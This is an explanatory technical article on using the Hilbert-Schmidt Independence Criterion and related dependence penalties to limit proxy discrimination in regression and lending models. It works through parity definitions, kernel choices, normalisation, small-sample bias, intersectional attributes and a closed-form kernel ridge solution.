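# Penalising dependence between predictions and protected attributes: how the Hilbert-Schmidt penalty works and whether it limits proxy discrimination

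## The problem: models that recover a protected attribute from other inputs

Lenders, insurers and employers use statistical models to score people, and law or policy often requires that the scores not depend on protected attributes such as race, sex or age. A model can depend on a protected attribute without having it as an input, because other inputs carry much of the same information. One family of remedies changes training, which normally minimises prediction error, by adding a penalty that grows as the predictions become more statistically dependent on the protected attribute. The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which measures dependence using similarity scores, is one such penalty.

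### Why deleting the attribute fails

A lender might delete race from its records and train a model to predict repayment from postcode, income and surname. Each of these inputs is a proxy, which is an input or combination of inputs from which someone could partly recover the protected attribute. If 1 in 1,000 members of group A have a certain surname, compared with 1 in 10,000 other people, having that surname multiplies the odds of belonging to A by ten. An applicant with the surname then has about an 81% probability of belonging to A in a neighbourhood where A makes up 30% of residents, and about a 34% probability where A makes up 5%.

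US analysts routinely make this calculation, which is called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) describes its use in fair-lending enforcement, where race is often missing from the records. The method assumes that surname and place of residence are independent within each group, which is only roughly true. *STRATA* (Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor, 2025) still reports that BISG was about 85% accurate on Florida voters, but in a three-state sample of voters it labelled 28.0% of non-White people as White. Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor work for a company, aequumAI, and were proposing a competing method. A lending model needs no explicit step of this kind, because a flexible model given surname and postcode will tend to learn to combine them if doing so helps predict the recorded outcome.

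*Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) gives an example from the Adult data set, a standard benchmark of census records. In the data, about 30% of men and 11% of women have a high income, a gap of 0.19. A naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats the inputs as unrelated within each income class, widened the gap to 0.34 in its predictions. When sex was removed as an input, the gap was still 0.28. Logistic regression did not widen the gap, but removing sex only reduced it from 0.189 to 0.184.

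Two equations from the same paper show how this happens. Let the input be $X$, the attribute $S = X + \varepsilon_S$ and the model's output $Y = X + \varepsilon_Y$, with independent noise terms. Once $X$ is known, $S$ adds nothing to a prediction of $Y$, so the model makes no direct use of the attribute. But $Y$ and $S$ are still correlated because both depend on $X$. If each noise term has a quarter of the variance of $X$, the correlation is 0.8. Deleting $S$ ensures that $Y$ is independent of $S$ *given the inputs*, but leaves their overall dependence unchanged.

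A developer can measure how strong the proxies are in a given data set. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) did this in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* by training a second model to predict the attribute from the remaining inputs and recording how often it ranked a random member of the group above a random non-member. They also flipped favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones for the disadvantaged group in the training data, then tested on unaltered data. Proxies together with skewed outcomes proved far more harmful than a shortage of records from the group. This makes sense because the skewed outcomes contain a group difference that the model can use the proxies to reproduce.

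At one working lender, excluding race and gender left errors that differed by group, but they were less one-sided than in the textbook case. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from the lender, a US online platform. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and loans to men returned 8.3%, against 9.1% for women. A lower return suggests that the lender charged too little for the risk. The lender withheld its risk score, so the auditors built a substitute from the same inputs. The substitute underestimated default risk for Black borrowers, which worked in their favour, and overestimated it for women.

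Large language models, which some lenders now use in underwriting, also respond to proxies. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models two versions of each of 8,373 real mortgage applications. One version described the actual neighbourhood, where minority residents were concentrated, and the other described a mostly White neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, denied 54.7% of New York applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods, but 34.0% of the same applications with a mostly White neighbourhood substituted. Another, Mistral-7B, showed almost no gap. The prompt stated the neighbourhood's minority share as a percentage, which is an unusually plain proxy, but a subtler cue can be enough. When the experiments in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) replaced race with the name of the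 applicant's university, the models still quoted different interest rates.

### Treatment, impact and two kinds of parity

Anti-discrimination law separates two complaints. Disparate treatment is deciding on the basis of the protected attribute or a stand-in for it. Disparate impact is an unequal result from a rule that is neutral on its face, and a lender can usually defend such a rule by showing that it tracks creditworthiness. The boundary between the two is blurred exactly where proxies come in. Coots and colleagues describe disparate treatment as a decision intentionally based on race or gender, while Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, counts the use of proxies too. (Sharma works for the lending company Upstart and writes in a personal capacity.)

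Writers also disagree about what makes something a proxy. Credit scores differ between demographic groups, but practitioners accept them as inputs. The US Federal Reserve's definition, as Sharma reports it, could allow this because it counts an input as a proxy only if it predicts the outcome purely through its association with the group. Sharma objects that this test ties the answer to one prediction task and ignores how much the input reveals about group membership. A wider definition, which counts any input associated with the group, is more useful here because a dependence penalty measures association regardless of the reason for it. Under that definition, calling an input a proxy does not settle whether using it is wrong. The disagreement extends to proxy discrimination, meaning unequal treatment that works through proxies when the attribute itself is not used. Some definitions depend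 on the use of the proxy and others on the unequal outcome.

Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group, which makes them statistically independent of the protected attribute. Mean parity requires only that the average prediction be the same. Suppose everyone in group A scores 50, while half of group B scores 20 and the other half 80. Both averages are 50, so mean parity holds, but a lender that approves scores above 60 would approve half of group B and nobody in group A. The two conditions are equivalent for yes-or-no decisions, where the average determines the whole distribution, but not for scores.

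Neither condition mentions accuracy. If the groups' recorded repayment rates differ, even a model that predicted every repayment correctly would violate both.

### Ridge regression, kernels and Gaussian processes

Regularised regression fits a model by minimising its errors plus a charge for complexity. In ridge regression the charge is a number $\lambda$ times the squared size of the weights. With one input and no constant term, the best weight is

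$$w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \lambda}.$$

For the two data points (1, 2) and (2, 4), $\lambda = 0$ gives $w = 2$, a perfect fit, and $\lambda = 5$ gives $w = 1$. The charge pulls the model away from the data and towards something simpler. A dependence penalty works in the same way with a different pull, and the full cost becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert^2 + \eta\, D\big(f(x), s\big),$$

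where $D$ measures dependence between the predictions and the protected attribute $s$, and the penalty weight $\eta$ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to reduce it.

A kernel is a similarity score for pairs of inputs. A common choice is $k(x, x') = \exp(-(x - x')^2 / 2\ell^2)$, where $\ell$ sets how far apart two inputs can be and still count as similar. With incomes in thousands and $\ell = 10$, incomes of 30 and 32 have a similarity of 0.98, while incomes of 30 and 60 have a similarity of 0.01.

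Every kernel also defines a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space. With the kernel above, these are weighted sums of smooth bumps centred on different inputs, together with the limits of such sums. A function's size in this space, $\lVert f \rVert$, is large if the function changes abruptly between similar inputs. The smallest function that equals +1 at an income of 30 and −1 at 60 has a squared size of about 2. Moving the second point from 60 to 32 raises that to about 101. Kernel ridge regression chooses a function from this space with a penalty of $\lambda$ times its squared size, so it can fit curves while avoiding sharp jumps that the data do not justify.

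A Gaussian process uses the same kernel to define a prior over functions, a probability distribution that describes which functions are plausible before any outcomes are known. The function's values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, with the kernel as covariance. Suppose the prior mean is zero and we then learn that the function equals 1 at an income of 30. Its expected value at 32 becomes 0.98, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. At 60, its expected value is 0.01 and the uncertainty has hardly fallen.

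Kernel ridge regression and Gaussian process regression are closely linked, and *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2018) reviews the connections. If the outcomes have normally distributed noise and $\lambda$ matches the noise level, the kernel ridge fit is the most probable function under the Gaussian process. Penalties in kernel ridge regression correspond to priors in the Gaussian process, so a fairness penalty can have a prior of its own.

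### Where the dependence penalty came from

Kamishima and colleagues introduced a penalty of this kind for classification in 2012. Their measure of dependence was mutual information, the amount that knowing the prediction tells one about the attribute, and they added it to logistic regression. On the Adult data the results were:

| Logistic regression | Gap between men and women | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
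| With sex as an input | 0.189 | 0.851 |
| Without sex | 0.184 | 0.850 |
| Penalty, η = 5 | 0.143 | 0.842 |
| Penalty, η = 15 | 0.050 | 0.801 |
| Penalty, η = 30 | 0.010 | 0.769 |

The penalty narrowed the gap, which deleting the protected attribute could not do. The last row deserves some suspicion, however, because at η = 30 the model nearly closed the gap largely by predicting "low" for almost everyone. Predicting "low" for everyone would be right about 76% of the time, because about that share of the people in the data have a low income.

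The 2012 method also handled only one attribute with a few discrete values, and its cost function had local minima where fitting could get stuck. In *Fair Kernel Learning*, Pérez-Suay, Laparra and colleagues (2017) replaced mutual information with HSIC and logistic regression with kernel ridge regression. The best fit then has an exact formula, and the method can take several attributes at once, including continuous ones. They also found that the trade-off between accuracy and dependence was generally better when the kernel model kept the protected attribute as an input. In a synthetic example, a penalised model that included the attribute had the same dependence as an ordinary kernel model that excluded it, with around 30% less prediction error. This is awkward for a lender, because the version that does best on disparate impact uses the protected attribute directly, which most plainly involves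 disparate treatment.

Li, Pérez-Suay and colleagues (2022) introduced the Gaussian process interpretation of the HSIC penalty in *Kernel dependence regularizers and Gaussian processes with applications to algorithmic fairness*, having posted a first version in November 2019. In this interpretation, the penalty amounts to a modified prior that makes functions that track the attribute less plausible. The journal version's highlights list uncertainty estimates and a principled way to choose the model's settings as practical benefits.

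*Fair Kernel Regression Through Cross-Covariance Operators* (Perez-Suay, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2023) extends the kernel approach to equalised odds, which requires equal true and false positive rates across groups. *MIFair* (2026) generalises the mutual-information penalty to other notions of fairness. Practitioners can have fewer ready-made options than the literature describes. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), the open-source toolkit AIF360 offers the 2012 penalty only for logistic regression.

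### Independent predictions, proxies still in use

A small experiment in the 2012 paper shows why a low dependence score is hard to interpret. Kamishima and colleagues generated one input, $a$, that was independent of a two-valued attribute, and a second, $b$, equal to $a + 1$ in one group and $a - 1$ in the other. The second input is therefore a proxy. They concluded that the penalty leads the model to ignore inputs that depend on the attribute. The weights they print point to something else. At η = 150 the model gives $a$ a weight of about 55 and $b$ a weight of about −53, and then adds a constant of roughly −54 in one group and +54 in the other. Substituting for $b$ reduces the score to about $2.3a - 0.6$ in the first group and $2.0a - 0.5$ in the second. The predictions are almost free of the attribute, yet the proxy has nearly the largest weight in the model, and a constant that depends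 on group membership cancels its effect. (Within a group $a$ and $b$ differ only by a constant, so the division of weight between them is partly arbitrary.)

This is a success if proxy discrimination is defined by outcomes, but if it is defined by use, the model relies on a proxy and also uses the attribute itself. The experiment's conditions were also favourable, because the true attribute was recorded for every person and the test data were generated in the same way as the training data. A lender may have only a BISG estimate of race, its population of applicants may change, and it may use a cut-off to turn scores into decisions. If a penalty makes predictions nearly independent of a recorded attribute, how much proxy discrimination has it prevented in a working system, for which people, and under what assumptions?

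## Choosing the kind of independence and measuring it

A dependence penalty removes only the kind of dependence that its measure detects, so a developer first has to decide what should be independent of what. The usual options are equal average predictions across groups, equal distributions of predictions across groups, and equal distributions across groups among people who share an outcome or some other accepted characteristic. A model can meet one of these criteria and badly fail another.

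### Equal averages or equal distributions

Mean parity requires $\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid s]=\mathbb{E}[f(x)]$ for every value of the protected attribute $s$. Its main advantage is that it leaves the model more freedom than full independence does. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel, 2026) points out that full independence also restricts the spread and tails of the predictions, which can reduce accuracy even when the averages already agree. Its example is a job site that recommends vacancies with the same average salary to every demographic group, but still lets the recommendations reflect different preferences for remote work or flexible hours.

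The accuracy lost by enforcing mean parity is also predictable. *Mean Parity Fair Regression in RKHS* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2023) considers mixtures of the most accurate model and the most accurate model that satisfies mean parity. With squared error, an equal mixture halves the gap between each group's average prediction and the overall average, and loses a quarter as much accuracy as full mean parity would.

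Its weakness is that equal averages can hide unequal decisions, as they did for the lender with a cut-off of 60. Li and colleagues note that in a model of income, one sex could fill the whole top 10%. A four-person example makes it easier to compare measures. If the scores are 1 and 5 in group A, and 3 and 3 in group B, both groups average 3, but a cut-off at 4 selects half of A and nobody in B.

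Wei and colleagues prove that the disparity in means never exceeds the disparity in distributions, which they measure as the average distance scores would have to move to turn each group's distribution into the overall one. However, a small disparity in means does not guarantee a small disparity in distributions. In the four-person example, the disparity in means is 0, but the scores in each group would have to move by 1 point on average.

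Demographic parity rules this out. If the score is independent of the attribute, so is anything computed from the score alone, including a decision at any cut-off. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017) call this invariance under post-processing in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*. A lender that expects to move its cut-off as funding costs change needs this property. Mean parity makes more sense where the prediction is what people receive, as with an insurance premium. Even then, two groups with the same average premium could contain very different numbers of people who cannot afford cover.

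### The dispute over justified differences

The main objection to unconditional parity, in either form, is that it also removes differences that some people regard as justified. The American Civil Liberties Union reported that African American adults in Washington State were 2.8 times as likely as Anglo American adults to face a misdemeanour cannabis charge. Ritov and colleagues argue that this ratio alone does not establish discrimination, because rates of cannabis use might differ between the two groups. If those rates did differ, a system that charged every user and nobody else would violate demographic parity.

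Their alternative is conditional parity, which requires independence only among people who share some characteristic $z$:

$$f(x) \perp s \mid z.$$

If $z$ is the true outcome, this condition is equalised odds, and a perfect predictor satisfies it. If $z$ is a factor the decision-maker may legitimately use, such as job grade, the condition compares people within the same grade. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) gives "independence" as another name for demographic parity and "separation" as another name for equalised odds. A further condition, "sufficiency", requires a given score to correspond to the same outcome rate in every group.

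The choice of $z$ can reverse a conclusion. In 1973 the graduate division at Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Within departments, however, there was a small bias in favour of women, who tended to apply to departments that admitted fewer people. Someone who thinks the university unfairly gave those departments too few places would not accept department as a justification for the overall gap. Ritov and colleagues also warn that conditioning on a proxy makes the requirement vacuous. If $z$ includes postcode, an insurer can vary its prices by postcode as much as it likes and still meet the requirement.

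Unconditional parity can also hold when individual departments treat groups unequally, because the differences can cancel out in the total. A firm could even satisfy it by choosing the best applicants from one group and random applicants from another, as long as it selected both at the same rate. *Practical Approaches for Fair Learning with Multitype and Multivariate Sensitive Attributes* (Liu, van Breugel and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2012 argument that such careless selection can hurt fairness in the long run.

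The reply is that the recorded outcomes may be biased. Suppose a lender's records show that 80% of group A and 70% of group B repaid. The records may be correct, or 80% of each group may have repaid, with a tenth of group B wrongly listed as defaulters. In both cases, a model that exactly reproduces the records satisfies equalised odds as measured against them. If the records are wrong, the model wrongly rejects a tenth of group B, which demographic parity would have prevented. If the records are correct, demographic parity forces the model to ignore a real difference, which makes it less accurate.

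Li and colleagues assume the first case, that historical bias has corrupted the training outcomes, so accuracy in predicting them is not necessarily the right standard. In their synthetic example, the true quantity is independent of the attribute, but the recorded outcome adds a fixed amount for people on one side of a threshold in the attribute and subtracts it for everyone else. Deleting the attribute leaves much of the bias in place, because another input has a correlation of 0.71 with the attribute. Removing the attribute's influence from that input also fails, because the sign of the true quantity depends on the product of the attribute and the cleaned input, and neither predicts the sign alone. A penalty on the predictions lets the model keep both. This is a good argument for penalising predictions instead of cleaning inputs, but the example assumes the disputed premise.

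A developer cannot tell from the lender's records which case applies. To justify full parity on these grounds, the developer needs outside evidence about where the base-rate gap comes from, such as a fresh check on a sample of outcomes. If only half the gap is error, full parity overcorrects. The argument seems strongest where the outcome is a human judgement, such as a performance review or a decision to arrest. It is weaker for loan repayment but still has some force, because a lender that charges one group more may cause some of that group's defaults.

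### From covariance to HSIC

*Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005) introduced HSIC as a general measure of dependence. It extends ordinary covariance, which detects only straight-line relations and can therefore be zero even when two variables are dependent. In that case, some function of one variable still has non-zero covariance with some function of the other. HSIC checks many pairs of functions at once.

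One kernel, $m$, supplies the functions of the prediction, and another, $l$, supplies the functions of the attribute. The cross-covariance operator $\Sigma_{fs}$ collects all their covariances:

$$\langle g, \Sigma_{fs}\, h \rangle = \mathrm{Cov}\big[g(f(x)),\, h(s)\big].$$

The cross-covariance operator works like a table with a row for each basic function of the prediction and a column for each basic function of the attribute, where each entry is the covariance between the two functions. HSIC is the sum of the squared entries, which is the operator's squared Hilbert-Schmidt norm. With linear kernels, the table has a single entry, the ordinary covariance. A quadratic kernel adds squares, so the table also reflects differences in spread. Gaussian kernels, the bump-shaped similarity scores used earlier for income, add infinitely many functions, enough that the entries are all zero only if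 the prediction and the attribute are independent.

Nobody has to write out the table, because similarity scores between pairs of people are enough to estimate the sum. For $n$ people,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(MHLH).$$

The matrix $M$ holds the similarity of each pair's predictions, $M_{ij}=m(f_i,f_j)$, and $L$ holds the similarity of their attributes, $L_{ij}=l(s_i,s_j)$. The centring matrix $H = I-\frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ has $1-\frac{1}{n}$ on the diagonal and $-\frac{1}{n}$ elsewhere. Multiplying $L$ by $H$ on both sides subtracts the row and column averages, leaving similarity above or below average. The trace $\mathrm{Tr}(MHLH)$ is the sum of the products of matching entries in $M$ and $HLH$. It is large if people with similar attributes tend to get similar predictions.

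Take four people with attribute values $s=(1,1,0,0)$ and predictions $(3,5,1,3)$. A linear kernel multiplies the two values, so

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}9&15&3&9\\15&25&5&15\\3&5&1&3\\9&15&3&9\end{pmatrix},\qquad HLH=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\-1&-1&1&1\\-1&-1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries of $M$ sum to 80 for pairs in the same group and 64 for pairs in different groups. The trace is therefore $(80-64)/4=4$, and dividing by $n^2=16$ gives an HSIC of 0.25. The covariance between prediction and attribute is 0.5, and its square is also 0.25.

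### What each choice of kernel detects

The choice of kernels determines which target the penalty pursues:

| Kernel on predictions | Kernel on attribute | What a value of zero means |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | No straight-line relation |
| Linear | Gaussian, or one indicator per group | Mean parity |
| Gaussian | Gaussian, or one indicator per group | Demographic parity |

These statements concern the population value of HSIC, not a sample estimate. Li and colleagues use a linear kernel on predictions for most of their work because it leads to the Gaussian process interpretation, so their penalty aims at mean parity. Describing HSIC as a measure of full independence can easily obscure this.

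The choice of kernel affects whether HSIC detects a dependence. For scores of 1 and 5 in group A and 3 and 3 in group B, HSIC is exactly 0 with linear kernels. With a Gaussian kernel of width 2 on the predictions, it is 0.022, because the scores in B are identical and those in A are far apart.

A linear kernel on the attribute can miss even a difference in average predictions between groups. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.3 at age 25, 0.1 at age 45 and 0.3 at age 65, with equal numbers of people at each age. The covariance between age and risk is zero, so a penalty with linear kernels would not penalise these differences. The same can happen with three ethnic groups if a developer codes them 0, 1 and 2 in a single column. Using one indicator column per group avoids this. Wei and colleagues show that a polynomial kernel also works if its degree is at least one less than the number of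 groups.

Petrulionyte and colleagues tested this failure in a simulation with two inputs. The average of the first input varied with the attribute along a wavy curve, designed so that the two had no linear correlation. The second input had a constant average, but its spread changed with the attribute. A method aimed at mean parity should rely less on the first input and keep using the second. The HSIC penalty with linear kernels detected none of the first input's dependence on the attribute. Their own method, which estimates the conditional average by repeatedly regressing the current predictions on the attribute, stayed close to the best possible trade-off over nearly the whole range.

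The result is stronger evidence against the linear kernel than against HSIC. Petrulionyte and colleagues used the linear version because a Gaussian kernel on the attribute needs a similarity for every pair of people, or about 4.4 billion pairs for the 66,666 training records in their largest data set. Linear kernels may also do well enough in practice. On real crime data from 1,994 US communities, with ten demographic measures as the protected attribute, the linear HSIC penalty matched the new method over most of the range.

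A Gaussian kernel brings a choice of width, or bandwidth, and both extremes defeat the purpose. If the width is very large compared with the differences between predictions, the kernel is approximately

$$1-\frac{(f_i-f_j)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the width. Centring removes every term that involves only one person, which leaves $f_i f_j/\sigma^2$, a linear kernel divided by a large number. Raising the width from 2 to 20 in the four-person example reduces HSIC from 0.022 to about 0.000005. If the width is tiny, each prediction is similar only to itself. For a 0/1 attribute with group shares $p$ and $q$, a linear kernel on the attribute and no tied predictions, HSIC is then $pq/n$ whatever the predictions are, so the penalty gives the model no direction in which to improve.

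Liu, van Breugel and colleagues set the width to the median distance between pairs, a common rule of thumb that gives 2 in the four-person example. The rule is a sensible default, but a developer who compares HSIC values across models has to use the same rule, and preferably the same width, for all of them.

### Rare groups and normalisation

An HSIC value is hard to interpret without the sizes of the groups. Let a 0/1 attribute have shares $p$ and $q=1-p$, and let the average predictions in the two groups be $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$. The covariance is

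$$\mathrm{Cov}(f,s)=\mathbb{E}[fs]-\mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[s]=p\mu_1-p\,(p\mu_1+q\mu_0)=pq\,(\mu_1-\mu_0),$$

so with linear kernels

$$\mathrm{HSIC}=(pq\times\text{group gap})^2.$$

An HSIC of 0.0001 can correspond to a large gap between groups when one group is small. The gap is 0.04 if the groups are equal in size, but 0.21 if one group makes up 5% of the population. With a group of 1%, the model could predict a probability of 1 for every member and 0 for everyone else, and HSIC would still be below 0.0001. During training, the penalty for the same gap is about 28 times smaller with a 5% group than with equal groups. The penalty therefore protects small minorities least, unless the developer corrects for group size.

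A Gaussian kernel on the predictions does not solve this, because the factor for group size stays the same. HSIC for a 0/1 attribute is then $(pq)^2$ times the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel measure of the distance between the two groups' prediction distributions.

Normalisation helps to some extent. HSIC resembles a squared covariance, and Li and colleagues discuss a version that resembles a squared correlation. It replaces $\Sigma_{fs}$ with

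$$V_{fs}=\Sigma_{ff}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{fs}\,\Sigma_{ss}^{-1/2}.$$

They had a practical reason for wanting this. If the fitting procedure can adjust the attribute kernel's width, it can lower the penalty by changing the width and leave the predictions as unfair as before. Full normalisation loses the exact formula for the best fit, so they normalise only on the attribute's side. With a sufficiently rich kernel, the penalty is then the amount of variance in the predictions that the attribute can explain, whatever the kernel's width. (In practice they add a small constant to make the matrix invertible, so some sensitivity to the width can remain.)

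For two groups this explained variance is $pq\times\text{gap}^2$. The two situations that shared an HSIC of 0.0001 now have values of 0.0004 for the equal groups and 0.0021 for the 5% group. A given gap still gets less weight when one group is rare, but by a factor of about 5 instead of 28. A developer who wants every group to count equally can divide each group's indicator by its share, which turns the penalty into a sum of squared deviations from the overall average. This makes the penalty noisier, because the averages of small groups are estimated from few people. In a sample of 1,000, a 5% group has 50 members, and if predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2, its average has a standard error of about 0.03.

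HSIC also depends on the scale of the predictions. With linear kernels, moving every prediction halfway towards the overall mean reduces HSIC by three quarters but leaves the ranking unchanged, so a lender that approves the top tenth of applicants would approve the same people. Dividing the explained variance by the total variance of the predictions avoids this problem. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio as one of its fairness metrics. In the example with predictions of 3, 5, 1 and 3, the ratio is 0.5, so half the variation in scores lies between the groups. It is probably the easiest number to report, although like any measure based on averages it would be 0 in the cut-off example. Liu, van Breugel and colleagues normalise the kernel measure itself to a score between 0 and 1, which can cover full independence. However,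 this requires inverting large matrices, and the computing time grows with the cube of the sample size unless the developer approximates them.

In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative to HSIC that penalises the angle between the two groups' distributions in the kernel's feature space, which makes the penalty less sensitive to scale. They report smaller fairness gaps and steadier trade-offs than with earlier penalties on four tabular data sets and one image data set, all with yes-or-no outcomes and two groups. Their theoretical argument is less convincing. They prove that for normal distributions their measure never exceeds the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, but a smaller value for the same predictions does not necessarily mean better control of dependence.

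### Small samples

The estimator $\mathrm{Tr}(MHLH)/n^2$ is biased upwards, because chance produces some covariance in any sample and squaring prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling. With linear kernels and predictions that are independent of a 0/1 attribute, its expected value is about $pq\,\mathrm{Var}(f)/n$. For 100 people in two equal groups and predictions with a standard deviation of 0.2, this is 0.0001, the same value that a real gap of 0.04 between the groups' mean predictions would produce. With 10,000 people it falls to 0.000001.

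The bias matters most for models that train on small batches of records. It grows with the variance of the predictions, so the penalty also pushes the model to make its predictions more alike, which has nothing to do with fairness. Small batches can also miss rare groups. If a group makes up 5% of the records, about 19% of random batches of 32 contain none of its members, and the penalty is zero in those batches.

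Unbiased estimators exist, but they can return negative values. Lee and colleagues use one for distance covariance, a close relative of HSIC that is computed from distances between people instead of similarities. With large enough samples, the negative values they saw were only slightly below zero, and they argue that such values do no harm in training because they indicate negligible dependence.

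### Several attributes at once

A developer who has to protect both sex and race might add one penalty for each. This can miss a disparity that depends on the combination. Suppose the four combinations of sex and group are equally common and the model gives these scores:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 1 | −1 |
| Women | −1 | 1 |

The score is the product of sex and group, with men and group A coded as +1 and women and group B as −1. It has the same distribution, with mean 0, for men as for women and for A as for B, so separate HSIC penalties for sex and group would both be zero with any kernels. Yet sex and group together determine the score. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering.

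Measuring dependence on the attributes jointly solves this, but the kernel matters. Putting sex and group into one vector with a linear kernel does not help, because HSIC is then the sum of the two separate squared covariances. A Gaussian kernel on the vector would detect the pattern, and so would using one indicator for each of the four combinations. With those indicators and a linear kernel on the score, HSIC is 0.25.

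Lee and colleagues compare two joint penalties based on distance covariance. The first measures all the dependence among the prediction and the attributes, including the attributes' dependence on each other. Changing the model cannot remove that part, so the penalty cannot reach zero, and they expect training to become unstable when the penalty weight is large. To avoid this, they designed the second penalty, which combines the attributes into one vector and measures only the dependence between that vector and the prediction.

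Liu, van Breugel and colleagues tested joint penalties on several data sets. On KDD-Census, a large set of census records, their normalised score for joint dependence was 0.18 without a penalty. Two existing methods, which they adapted by adding a separate penalty for each attribute, reduced it to 0.10 and 0.15. Their joint penalty reduced it to 0.02, while accuracy fell only from 0.95 to 0.94. The joint method had an advantage because it trains on the measure they used for the comparison. It also worsened predictions much more on the data about crime in US communities, where squared error rose from 0.22 to 0.63 and joint dependence fell only from 0.27 to 0.11.

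Combinations are also smaller than the groups that form them. If women are half of a 5% minority, they make up 2.5% of the population. With an indicator for that combination and linear kernels, an HSIC of 0.0001 corresponds to a gap of 0.41 between them and everyone else. A joint penalty without a correction for group size can therefore detect an intersectional disparity but penalise it very little.

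### Penalties for error rates

A developer who prefers equalised odds needs a penalty on the dependence that remains once the outcome $y$ is known. With ordinary covariances, the quantity to penalise is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f,s)-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f,y)\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,s)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}.$$

The second term is the part of the dependence that the outcome accounts for. If the model predicts perfectly, so that $f=y$, the two terms cancel and there is no penalty, however large the base-rate gap. The kernel version has the same form, $V_{fs\mid y}=V_{fs}-V_{fy}V_{ys}$. Liu, van Breugel and colleagues use a 2007 result which implies that this operator is zero exactly when prediction and attribute are independent given the outcome, provided the kernels are rich enough and the outcome is included alongside the attribute. In 2023, Perez-Suay and colleagues used such an operator to extend the penalty to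 equalised odds, and also proposed a normalised version.

On the Adult census data, Liu, van Breugel and colleagues reduced the difference in true positive rates between groups from 0.19 to 0.04, while accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.83. An older constraint-based method reduced the difference to 0.01, with an accuracy of 0.81.

For a yes-or-no outcome, a simpler option is to compute HSIC separately among people who repaid and people who defaulted, then add the two values. This makes the shortage of data worse. In a sample of 1,000 loans, if a group makes up 5% of the sample and has a default rate of 10%, its false positive rate is calculated from only five people.

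## Fitting a kernel regression with the penalty

With squared error and a linear kernel on the predictions, both the prediction error and the penalty are quadratic functions of the predictions, so a developer can fit the penalised model exactly by solving one set of linear equations. A Gaussian kernel on the predictions would aim at full demographic parity, but the best fit would have no exact formula, so the developer would have to search for it step by step, as with a neural network.

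### From the data to a formula

The developer needs the inputs $x$, the recorded outcome $y$ and the protected attribute $s$ for each person in the training data. The penalty uses $s$ during training, but the finished system needs it for new applicants only if it is also one of the inputs, which is a separate decision. A single 0/1 column can encode two groups. With more than two, each group needs its own indicator column. Continuous inputs usually need rescaling so that one kernel width suits them all. The developer should set aside validation and test records before fitting anything, and compute the scaling from the training records alone.

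Next come the kernels, $k$ for the inputs (often Gaussian) and $l$ for the attribute. The objective is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)^2+\frac{\lambda}{n}\lVert f\rVert^2+\eta\,\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}(f,s).$$

The ridge charge is written here as $\lambda/n$, which puts $\lambda$ on the same scale as the noise variance of the matching Gaussian process.

A standard result, the representer theorem, says that the best function is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the training inputs, $f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i k(x_i,x)$. If $K$ holds the similarity of each pair's inputs, the predictions for the training records are $K\alpha$ and the squared size of the function is $\alpha^\top K\alpha$. Multiplying the objective by $n$ gives

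$$\lVert y-K\alpha\rVert^2+\lambda\,\alpha^\top K\alpha+\frac{\eta}{n}\,\alpha^\top K\,HLH\,K\alpha.$$

The derivative with respect to $\alpha$ is zero when

$$\alpha=\Big(K+\lambda I+\frac{\eta}{n}\,HLH\,K\Big)^{-1}y.$$

At $\eta=0$ this is ordinary kernel ridge regression. Pérez-Suay and colleagues published the solution in 2017, but two details could mislead someone who copies it. They sum the squared errors instead of averaging them, so their penalty weight $\mu$ equals $n\eta$. Their main formula also multiplies the two kernel matrices in the opposite order from the proof below it. The order matters, and the derivation above agrees with the proof.

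The same approach works for the simple equalised-odds penalty, which adds HSIC among people who repaid to HSIC among people who defaulted. That sum is still quadratic in the predictions, so the only change is that another matrix replaces $HLH$.

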